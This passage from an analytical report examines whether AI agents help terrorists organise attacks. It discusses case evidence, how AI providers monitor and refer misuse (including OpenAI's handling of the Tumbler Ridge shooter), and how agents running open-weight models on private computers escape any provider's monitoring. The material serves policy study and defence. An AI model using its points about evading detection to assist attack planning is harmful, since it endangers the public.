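Future use is harder to assess than current use. Terrorists have adopted some technologies widely and ignored others, so past adoption alone doesn't show how quickly they will take up agents. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that groups will rely mostly on commercial and open-source tools and exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software. It describes the likely result as "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If so, many groups could start using agents without deciding to, as the chatbots they already use gain the ability to carry out tasks.

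Studies can also appear years after the events they describe. Most of Juelich's interviewees described events from 2023 and 2024, and the study appeared in July 2026. If a violent group began using agents in late 2026, a comparable study might not appear until 2028 or later. So a low count of known cases today is better evidence about past use than about current use.

The Cambridge study, ICCT's plots and the Yemen group make 14 cases, counting Boko Haram as one. Only the Yemen case involves an agent, and the other 13 involve chatbots. This is too few to estimate how often agents help.

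### The cases sorted by barrier

| Barrier | What AI contributed | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Answers about weapons and unfamiliar equipment for Boko Haram, research for plotters elsewhere, engineering expertise in Yemen | Built, practised and tested |
| Planning | Advice on tactics and reviews of attacks for Boko Haram, planning and visualisation for plotters elsewhere | Decided whether to act on the advice |
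| Procurement | Logistics advice for Boko Haram | Foreign contacts supplied laptops and subscriptions |
| Coordination | Advice on smaller units for Boko Haram, an agent in place of engineers in Yemen | Boko Haram's AI units passed on questions and answers |
| Sustained execution | Repeated troubleshooting for Boko Haram, continuing software work in Yemen | Ran the operations and the physical test |

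The evidence that AI has helped violent groups and lone actors is strongest for knowledge and planning, where a chatbot can help by answering questions, and weakest for procurement. Boko Haram got its laptops and paid subscriptions through people it already knew. The best example of an AI agent doing a buyer's work is still the case of the Moscow procurement manager, who was not planning an attack.

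Boko Haram did not need AI to sustain its campaign, since Nigeria's jihadist insurgency began in 2009, long before its fighters had chatbots. Someone working alone might benefit more from an agent that tracks unfinished tasks and resumes them after a break. The twelve ICCT plots are more relevant to such a person, but they involved chatbots, which leave most of that work to the user.

Experienced groups may also gain more from AI than novices do. A commander who has led raids can tell which suggestions are useful and has fighters to try them with. Kempkey and colleagues expect wars to increase the danger from AI-assisted planning, partly because wars produce more radicalised people with operational experience. Similarly, skilled engineers supervised the coding projects in which agents achieved the most.

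### What would have happened without AI?

Researchers cannot know whether AI made a difference to a plot, because they cannot observe the same plot without AI. The GAO's covert test also lacked a comparison without AI, but its investigators could have repeated the exercise with a search engine.

The uplift ratio shows what is missing. Suppose that plotters with AI are *U* times as likely to succeed as the same people without it, and that AI never causes a plot to fail that would otherwise have succeeded. The share of successful AI-assisted attacks that would have failed without AI is then

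*share* = 1 − 1/*U*

The share is about 29% if *U* is 1.4, the rough estimate from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. It is 50% if *U* is 2 and 80% if *U* is 5. Researchers cannot estimate *U* from case files, because the files describe only plotters who used AI. Even if researchers knew that *U* was 2, they could not tell which half of the successful attacks had depended on AI, since the chat logs in both halves might look the same.

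The formula also assumes that people would have attempted the attack anyway. The comparison would leave out anyone who started planning only because a chatbot made an attack seem manageable.

How much an AI's answer helps also depends on where else the user could have found it. Without AI, Boko Haram could still have asked its foreign contacts, searched the internet or learned from its own commanders. A lone plotter with no contacts has fewer alternatives, so the same answer could help that person more, even though Boko Haram was better able to act on it.

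Researchers could get closer to an answer by using the timing of the training. If some ISWAP commanders learned to use AI in 2023 and others in 2025, researchers could compare their units' casualties and the size of their attacks over the years in between. A change only in the units trained early would suggest that the training had an effect. But leaders may have chosen their best commanders first, and the trainers may have taught them more than how to use AI. Researchers would therefore also need to know how both sets of units were performing before 2023.

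## Does using an AI agent make a scheme easier or harder to detect?

Police often stop a plot because someone who knew about it talked. An agent can reduce the number of people who know about a scheme, but if a company runs the agent, the company gets a record of the work. Which effect matters more depends on whom the agent replaces, whose computer it runs on, and whether the company notices warning signs and tells the police in time.

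The closest evidence comes from shootings in Canada and Florida whose perpetrators reportedly used ChatGPT. Both cases involved a chatbot, so they show how a company responds to what users write, but not how well it can spot a scheme in an agent's work.

### Fewer accomplices, more records

A group that replaces members with an agent has fewer people who could reveal the scheme, as the secrecy formula showed. An informant also can't pose as an accomplice for someone who isn't looking for one. Faster planning gives relatives less time to notice a change in behavior and police less time to investigate a tip. But an agent doesn't shorten visits to a target or practice with a weapon. In the US plot data, success fell more steadily as the number of preparatory acts rose than as planning time increased.

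For someone who would have acted alone anyway, a company-run agent mostly adds a way to get caught. But if someone who would have confided in a friend confides in an AI model instead, the company may be the only one able to report the plot.

An agent that works on a project for weeks leaves its provider with a record of instructions, drafts, bookings and messages to sellers. Sellers, banks and platforms keep their own records, but these help only if someone recognises what they mean. Blazakis warns in *Terrorist Financing in the Age of Large Language Models* that AI could also make financial deception easier.

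Al-Shabaab, a jihadist group in Somalia under heavy US air attack, restricts phones and internet access for fear of detection, according to *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026). Tricia Bacon, who studies terrorism at American University, expects the same pressure to affect the group's use of AI. Somalia's government has also installed AI-assisted cameras that track vehicles in Mogadishu, and Bacon says they have greatly reduced al-Shabaab's ability to use car bombs there.

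### How providers look for misuse

OpenAI's systems scan content automatically and send high-risk cases to human reviewers, according to DW. The company can ban a user's account and may give account data to the police if it identifies a credible threat. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can also block related accounts. Anthropic said it relies on automated safeguards, threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships.

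A reviewer can judge a plainly harmful question by itself. A project made up of ordinary tasks is harder to judge because the reviewer has to consider the tasks together, and even then they may be innocent. For example, someone who hires a van, orders 40 items and asks when a building opens may be setting up a market stall.

Bayes' rule shows how weak clues can add up. Suppose that one project in a million is an attack plan, and that each request is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. If the requests are independent clues, the odds that a project is an attack plan after *n* requests are about

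*odds* = 1.5ⁿ / 1,000,000

| Requests considered together | Chance that the project is an attack plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 670,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 300 |
| 30 | 1 in 6 |

A system that looked at each request separately would never find a reason for concern. But ordinary requests are rarely independent. Once a reviewer believes that someone is setting up a stall, the van and the 40 items add almost no information. If the 30 requests amount to only five independent clues, the chance is about 1 in 130,000.

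An agent's log can also show a plan without any violent intentions, whereas people may tell a chatbot about such intentions without describing a plan. Reviewers would find it easiest to recognise a plot if the same person left both kinds of log.

Even a complete record prevents an attack only if the company flags it, reviewers refer it, and the police act in time. If each step has a 70% chance, the record stops the plot about 34% of the time, which matches the risk from four accomplices in the earlier invented example. At 50% per step, the chance is about 13%, and replacing the accomplices with an agent would make the plot safer for the plotter.

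### What OpenAI saw before the shootings

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at a school, and then died by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that human reviewers had considered whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect's ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn't Alert Police*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says that the chats described gun violence over several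 days and that about a dozen employees debated notifying the police.

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. When the shooter's name became public, the company found a second account, so the ban had not kept Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised for not alerting the police before the attack.

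*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in September, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety staff (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

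OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referral. O'Leary says that someone may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat, and that the company would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. An agent would need some of those details to book or buy things for an attack, so its log could contain them even if the user never mentioned violence.

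A referral in June 2025 would have given the police about eight months to intervene. Nobody can know whether they would have prevented the attack, since the person had described violence but had no known plan. Researchers also can't judge from this case whether OpenAI's original threshold was reasonable without knowing how many people wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

The Florida case concerns a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026) reports on a federal lawsuit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. By its own account, then, OpenAI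 had not recognised a threat it could report.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The case raises a similar problem to a project made up of ordinary tasks, because a factual answer can help an attacker even if the question looked harmless. In Canada, by contrast, the company saw the warning signs, and the dispute is about what it did next.

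### Models that no company watches

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. If someone runs an agent with such a model on their own computer, no AI company has a record of the project, and none can flag it, ban the user or call the police. The developer also can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

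Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that running a model privately takes some technical skill and suitable hardware. The largest models need far more memory than an ordinary home computer has, so many users would have to use a smaller, less capable one. This could matter a lot for difficult work, such as the drone software in Anthropic's tests, which the weaker model almost always failed to write.

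The loss of capability may not last long. Suppose the models people can run at home are a year behind the best ones. If the length of task that agents can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a home model can handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the best models can. But in a year, people could run an agent at home as capable as today's best.

An agent running an open-weight model on a private computer still has to use email, shops and banks to carry out a physical scheme, so other companies will have records of it even if no AI company does. Open-weight models are therefore a bigger problem for detecting schemes that take place mainly on a computer than for detecting physical ones. Better monitoring by AI companies would not cover privately run agents, so only other businesses, the police and people close to the plotter could detect these schemes.

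### Sharing warnings

Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, argues that AI companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each hold part of the information about terrorists' use of AI. She told the Washington Examiner that she wants a "fusion center" where officials with security clearances and company representatives could combine what they know. The centre could also test models in secret, to avoid publishing weaknesses that terrorists might exploit. It would require companies to trust the government with proprietary data and agencies to trust companies with intelligence.

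In *Closing the Gap*, Heath (2026) proposes a permanent system in which companies and governments submit reports, analysts check them, and members receive warnings. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body, could run it. GIFCT's current database contains digital fingerprints of known terrorist material, so it can match a known propaganda video but not a suspicious series of requests. GIFCT (2025) describes sessions in which members' safety teams already discuss threats and compare practices.

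Heath also wants regular red-team exercises on terrorism and permanent specialists in government AI institutes. Heath does red-team work for OpenAI and Anthropic and runs a company in that field, so the proposal would increase demand for such work. It does address a real gap, though, because the main risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not treat terrorism as a separate risk, although all three companies ban terrorist use of their tools.

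Sharing could also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly suspects a user and passes on the name, that person could lose access to several services without knowing why. Sharing only patterns of misuse would avoid this problem but would not help anyone find a particular plotter.

### Duties to report

Most information sharing between AI companies and the US government depends on voluntary commitments, according to the Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank. In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025) proposes a legal requirement to report incidents that occur after an AI system's release and could threaten national security.

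Existing laws and bills require less. In November 2025, the US House passed a bill that would require yearly assessments of terrorists' use of generative AI, according to MeriTalk, but Heath points out that the bill would place no duties on developers. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act contains little on malicious use of agents. A voluntary code for makers of general-purpose models is much more demanding.

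A duty to report could flood the police with false alarms. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 100 of whom are planning attacks, and its software wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000. It would flag about 50,000 harmless people. The table compares two invented thresholds for human reviewers.

| Threshold for referral | Plotters referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are plotters |
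|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| Low | 90 | 2,500 | 3% |

The lower threshold finds 10 more plotters but also gets 2,000 more harmless people reported to the police. If the law punished companies for missing a plot but not for reporting a harmless person, they would have good reason to choose the lower threshold. Police who received mostly false alarms might take longer to reach the real plots.

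### Identifying agents and checking buyers

When a person acts for someone else, agency law gives the other party ways to learn whom that person represents. Riedl and Desai argue that AI agents should disclose the same information, so that a seller can decide whether to do business with the user. An agent ID would give the seller this information only if it were linked to a verified person.

Identity checks would reduce the privacy of everyone who shops with an agent, and small sellers would have to pay for them. The checks could also delay lawful buyers or exclude people without the right documents. A narrower rule could require identification only for goods that are already restricted. It would also apply to people who run open-weight models, since they still need a seller.

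### Juelich's recommendations

Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, wants AI companies to test their safeguards against organised groups as well as isolated users. HSToday quotes her as saying the tests should use trained groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". She also asks companies, governments and researchers to share evidence sooner. HSToday lists urgent questions for governments, including which groups have received AI training and what more capable models could do for them.

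Realistic tests of this kind would take more time and money than sending a model a fixed list of questions. They would be more useful if every major provider ran them. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that strong safeguards at one company don't make society safer if others neglect theirs, because "we are only as strong as the weakest one". That argument supports common minimum standards, but those would not cover a model that someone had already downloaded and altered.

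### The privacy objection

People tell AI models about their health, debts, families and violent thoughts they would never act on. If they expect a company to read these conversations and call the police, some may stop asking for help. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the conflict between public safety and freedom from corporate and government surveillance. An agent makes the problem worse because it may also have access to the user's email, calendar and purchases.

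Monitoring can also spread to other uses. Bacon warns that in Somalia, tools the government acquires to fight terrorism become tools of political repression. The government can use its new system for monitoring Somali-language social media to track its critics as easily as al-Shabaab, and it doesn't have to go through a company to get the data.

Defenders of monitoring reply that companies already scan conversations automatically and that human reviewers need to see only a small number of them. O'Leary says OpenAI tries to protect the privacy of the vast majority of users while acting on threats to human life. On this view, companies must choose where to set the threshold for referral, and a narrow threshold for planned violence has little effect on most users.

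This reply is persuasive only if the criteria for referral stay narrow. OpenAI loosened its criteria before the Tumbler Ridge attack and promised further work on them afterwards. Each new attack will create pressure to loosen them again. Independent audits and a legal ban on using referred data for other purposes would help, though a government that wanted to monitor its critics could ignore both.

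Companies could also publish how many accounts they flag, how many they refer to the police, and how many of those referrals the police consider serious. The public could then compare the number of people whose privacy a company had invaded with the number of credible threats it had found. O'Leary has promised to work on transparency about OpenAI's reports to the police.

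## Would easier logistics mean more attacks, or worse ones?

If AI agents made attacks easier to organise, more people might attempt them, more attempts might succeed, or each success might do more damage. Kempkey and colleagues separate these effects with a standard formula from risk analysis:

*expected harm* = *attempts* × *success rate* × *severity*

Attempts are the attacks people try in a given period, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the average harm a successful attack causes.

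Suppose that people attempt 100 attacks a year, 20% succeed, and each success does 10 units of harm.

| Change | Attempts | Success rate | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20% | 10 | 200 |
| Attempts rise by a fifth | 120 | 20% | 10 | 240 |
| All three rise by a fifth | 120 | 24% | 12 | 346 |

Raising each quantity by a fifth increases the harm by 73%. Analysts could easily miss these increases because, with so few attacks, a rise in the success rate from 20% to 24% could be due to chance.

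The quantities also affect one another. If agents encouraged another 50 people to try, and only 5% of them succeeded, the number of successful attacks would rise from 20 to 22.5 while the success rate fell from 20% to 15%. The lower rate would look like an improvement even though more attacks had succeeded.

### One attacker in Norway

A few attacks can account for much of the harm. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Palombi and Gomis, 2016) covers plots in 30 European countries from 2000 to 2014. Lone actors killed 195 people, including 77 killed by Anders Breivik in Norway in 2011. Only a third of the 72 attacks killed anyone. Palombi and Gomis call lone actors "often grossly incompetent" and treat Breivik as an exception with "organization, discipline and patience".

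An agent might supply some of what the other attackers lacked. A second attack as deadly as Breivik's would have raised total deaths by 39%. If all the other attackers had killed 20% more people, the total would have risen by only 12%. Helping one disorganised person plan patiently could therefore add more deaths than slightly improving everyone's planning.

But Breivik's organisation explains less of the death toll than it seems to. The bomb, the more elaborate part of the attack, killed eight people. The other 69 died in the shooting, and Palombi and Gomis attribute the attack's deadliness largely to legally owned guns.

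### Two pairs of attacks

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks AI companies worry too much about weapons of mass destruction and too little about better-organised conventional attacks. In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, September 2026), Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing (5 killed) with the Oklahoma City bombing (168), and the San Bernardino shooting (14) with the Islamic State attacks in Paris (130). Brobst attributes the differences in death toll largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

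The bombings are a poor test of how much logistics matter because Brobst also credits the deadlier one, Oklahoma City, to "superior access to information". That explanation is doubtful too, since the Oklahoma City attackers had learned from military training, printed manuals and a novel by 1995, while the Boston attackers had the internet of 2013. Training and the choice of target probably mattered more than how much information each pair could find.

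In the other comparison, the number of attackers explains most of the gap. Paris had four and a half times as many attackers as San Bernardino (nine compared with two), and each killed about twice as many people on average. The Paris attackers also had an armed organisation behind them. An agent could help nine people arrive on time, but it couldn't provide the seven additional attackers.

Brobst chose four famous attacks, and the attacks in each pair differ in many ways. They show how much severity can vary, but not how much of the variation comes from organisation. The attackers' experience may also affect severity. In the European data, the 19% of lone actors with some military training or experience caused 29% of the deaths. Research cited by Kempkey and colleagues found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came back to join a plot at home, but that the plots they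 joined were more likely to kill.

### Which quantity would agents change?

Brobst mainly expects deadlier attacks. Kempkey and colleagues think AI-assisted planning is more likely to increase the number of attempts than their severity. They rate an increase in attempts a "realistic possibility" in the near term and "likely or probable" later. They rate an increase in severity "unlikely" in the near term and a "realistic possibility" later.

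Their severity ratings lag behind because of the gap between planning an attack and carrying it out. They think agents with access to purchasing platforms and robots could narrow that gap, but for now agents cannot get past checks on chemical purchases by themselves or put anything inside a guarded building.

Kempkey and colleagues also consider whether AI could help separate armed groups work together. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied groups through training, weapons and money, and they suggest, with low confidence, that AI might shorten such a process by handling routine communication and logistics. An agent could arrange meetings, but someone would still have to supply the weapons and money.

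CSIS expects AI to reinforce existing trends, including lone-actor violence. Its brief predicts "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", which would mainly raise their success rate. It expects few additional sophisticated attacks, because these need trust, money and experience, and it argues that AI does not replace the organisation that provides them.

This forecast will be hard to check. A British study of 143 attackers, reported in Police Professional's *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study*, found that lone attacks had already become more prominent over time and group attacks less so. If that trend continues, it will not show that AI contributed.

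Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke criticise the assumption that terrorists will quickly master each new technology and use it to catastrophic effect. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, they conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens the more likely ones, such as terrorists using it to plan attacks. They add that small efficiency gains can compound, as in the example above. If terrorists hand routine tasks to AI, they may also have more time to plan attacks, and more plots may succeed.

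Broekaert and Clarke draw on Audrey Kurth Cronin's lethal empowerment theory, an account of which technologies violent groups adopt. These tend to be accessible, cheap, portable, easy to hide, simple to use and sold ready-made, and they belong to a cluster of new technologies that strengthen one another. Commercial AI agents fit most of this description. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect that violent groups will use agents, but not that agents will make their attacks deadlier.

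They also describe a typical pattern of adoption, in which clumsy experiments lead to improvements, then a sharp rise in effective use, and finally countermeasures. If the adoption of agents follows this pattern, early users' poor results are weak evidence of how later users will do. But the pattern is hard to disprove, because a technology that never becomes useful to terrorists can always be described as still in its early phase.

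### Does tedious preparation filter people out?

Long preparation may prevent attacks by wearing people out. Someone impulsive or disorganised may want to carry out an elaborate attack but give up after weeks of forms, lists and unanswered messages. If so, an agent that kept the project going would help these people most, because patient plotters would have continued anyway.

Suppose an attack takes 30 weeks to prepare, and each week 10% of the remaining impulsive plotters and 2% of the remaining patient ones give up. Suppose also that half of those who give up do so out of tedium, and that an AI agent would keep that half from quitting.

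| Plotters | Still going after 30 weeks, without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | 4% | 21% |
| Patient | 55% | 74% |

The agent makes impulsive plotters about five times as likely to finish preparing, but patient ones only about a third more likely. If the two groups start out equal in size, the impulsive share of those who finish rises from 7% to 22%.

Whether easier logistics would lead to more attacks depends on why plotters give up. If nearly all of them quit because of doubt, fear or a new interest, an agent that removes the tedium will change little. Those who continue because of the agent may also fail at later stages. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2017) examined 55 lone actors and found that they were generally poor at keeping their plans secret. An agent that kept such a person working on a plot for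 longer would also give them more time to reveal it.

Data on mass shootings allow only a partial test of the filter. *Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) covers 171 public shootings in the United States between 1999 and 2024, excluding terrorism and gang violence. Nearly all the perpetrators acted alone. Planning time, where known, ranged from less than a day to several years and averaged about 10 months.

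Many of these people therefore stayed committed for a long time without an agent. But the study includes only people who attacked, so it cannot show how many others gave up. A few plans that took years could also have raised the average, and someone who planned a shooting for 10 months may have spent most of that time dwelling on a grievance rather than organising.

Impulsivity often appeared among the perpetrators, so the filter evidently does not stop all impulsive people. Some may persist anyway, and others may choose an attack that needs little preparation. For the second group, tedium limits how elaborate the attack is but does not prevent it.

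About 86% of the perpetrators in the study told someone about their violent thoughts or intentions, but the researchers had selected 171 cases with warning signs from the 370 shootings they found. If none of the perpetrators in the other 199 had told anyone, the share would be about 40%, which would still give other people many chances to intervene.

### Many attackers choose simple methods

According to CSIS, guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Groups stay with methods they trust because a failed experiment wastes money, embarrasses them and can expose their members. An agent that made a complicated method easier to organise would not remove these risks, so a group might still prefer a familiar one.

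Elaborate attacks also aren't always deadlier. In the European data, attackers with guns carried out about a third of the attacks and caused almost 90% of the deaths. Nearly a third of plots involved explosives, but these caused only 4% of the deaths, all of them in Norway. *Lone-Actor Terrorism in Europe* (Craciunas and Muro, 2025) likewise notes that lone actors' attacks are generally less complex than group plots but can still cause many casualties. Restricting access to guns could therefore limit severity more than preventing agents from helping with schedules.

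The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar distinction in 2010, after a failed car bombing in New York. He argues in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* that attacks are fairly easy for a loner who is willing to die, but much harder for an organisation that wants to make a statement. The organisation has to bring together people, a plot and materials, and will probably make a mistake. On this account, agents would help the organisation more than the loner.

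Schneier also thought that after September 11, small attacks no longer impressed terrorists' supporters. But by 2016, Palombi and Gomis observe, both al-Qaeda and Islamic State were encouraging followers to act alone, because lone attacks cause casualties and are hard to detect. The groups did not need AI to get around the difficulty of organising large plots.

### How many people want to attack?

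Schneier thinks terrorist attacks are rare partly because they are difficult, but even more because few people want to commit them. If he is right, the small number of willing people limits how far easier logistics could raise the number of attempts. Suppose again that people attempt 100 attacks a year. If the organising stops only 25 others who want to attack, removing that barrier can raise attempts by at most a quarter. If it stops 900, attempts could rise tenfold.

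Nobody knows how many would-be attackers are held back only by logistics, but the number is probably small, because anyone determined to attack can already choose a method that needs little organisation. The people held back are therefore mostly those who want to do something elaborate and will not settle for less. Helping them would probably add few attacks, but those attacks could be unusually severe.

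Even people in violent movements often have reasons not to kill on a large scale. *Why Radicalization Fails* (Simi and Windisch, 2020) used life-history interviews to identify five barriers to mass-casualty violence. People thought it would be counterproductive, preferred violence against individuals, turned to other things or became unavailable, fell out with others in their organisation, or had moral doubts. An agent might help someone short of time, and a person working alone with one would avoid conflict with fellow members. The agent would not affect the other three barriers unless it also changed the person's mind.

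These restraints are weakest among people who want destruction for its own sake. CSIS worries more about cults and nihilistic individuals than about groups that have supporters to lose. For such people, ability may be the main limit on how severe an attack is. But organisation and expertise have not always been enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had many scientists and engineers, yet CSIS says it had only limited success in turning biological agents into weapons.

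Peter Bergen, a journalist who has long covered terrorism, thinks this limit is weakening. In *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), he argues that earlier fears were exaggerated, since terrorists after September 11 only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. But he thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably enable terrorists to create pathogens. He takes this warning seriously partly because it comes from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. Those leaders know what their models can do, but they have no special knowledge of how well a terrorist group could run a laboratory.

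### Switching to a more elaborate plan

Easier logistics could lead to fewer successful attacks but more harm, if plotters switched from simple plans to elaborate ones. Suppose 100 plotters can choose between a simple attack, which does 3 units of harm and succeeds 60% of the time, and an elaborate one, which does 30 units and succeeds 5% of the time.

| What the 100 plotters do | Successful attacks | Expected harm |
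|---|---|---|
| Choose the simple attack | 60 | 180 |
| Choose the elaborate attack, and an agent doubles its chance of success | 10 | 300 |
| Choose the elaborate attack, but the agent only makes it look easier | 5 | 150 |

A government that counted only successful attacks would see a large improvement in both of the last two cases, even though the harm would have risen by two-thirds in the second. Much of the harm in that case would come from a few large attacks, so several quiet years could pass before anyone noticed the change.
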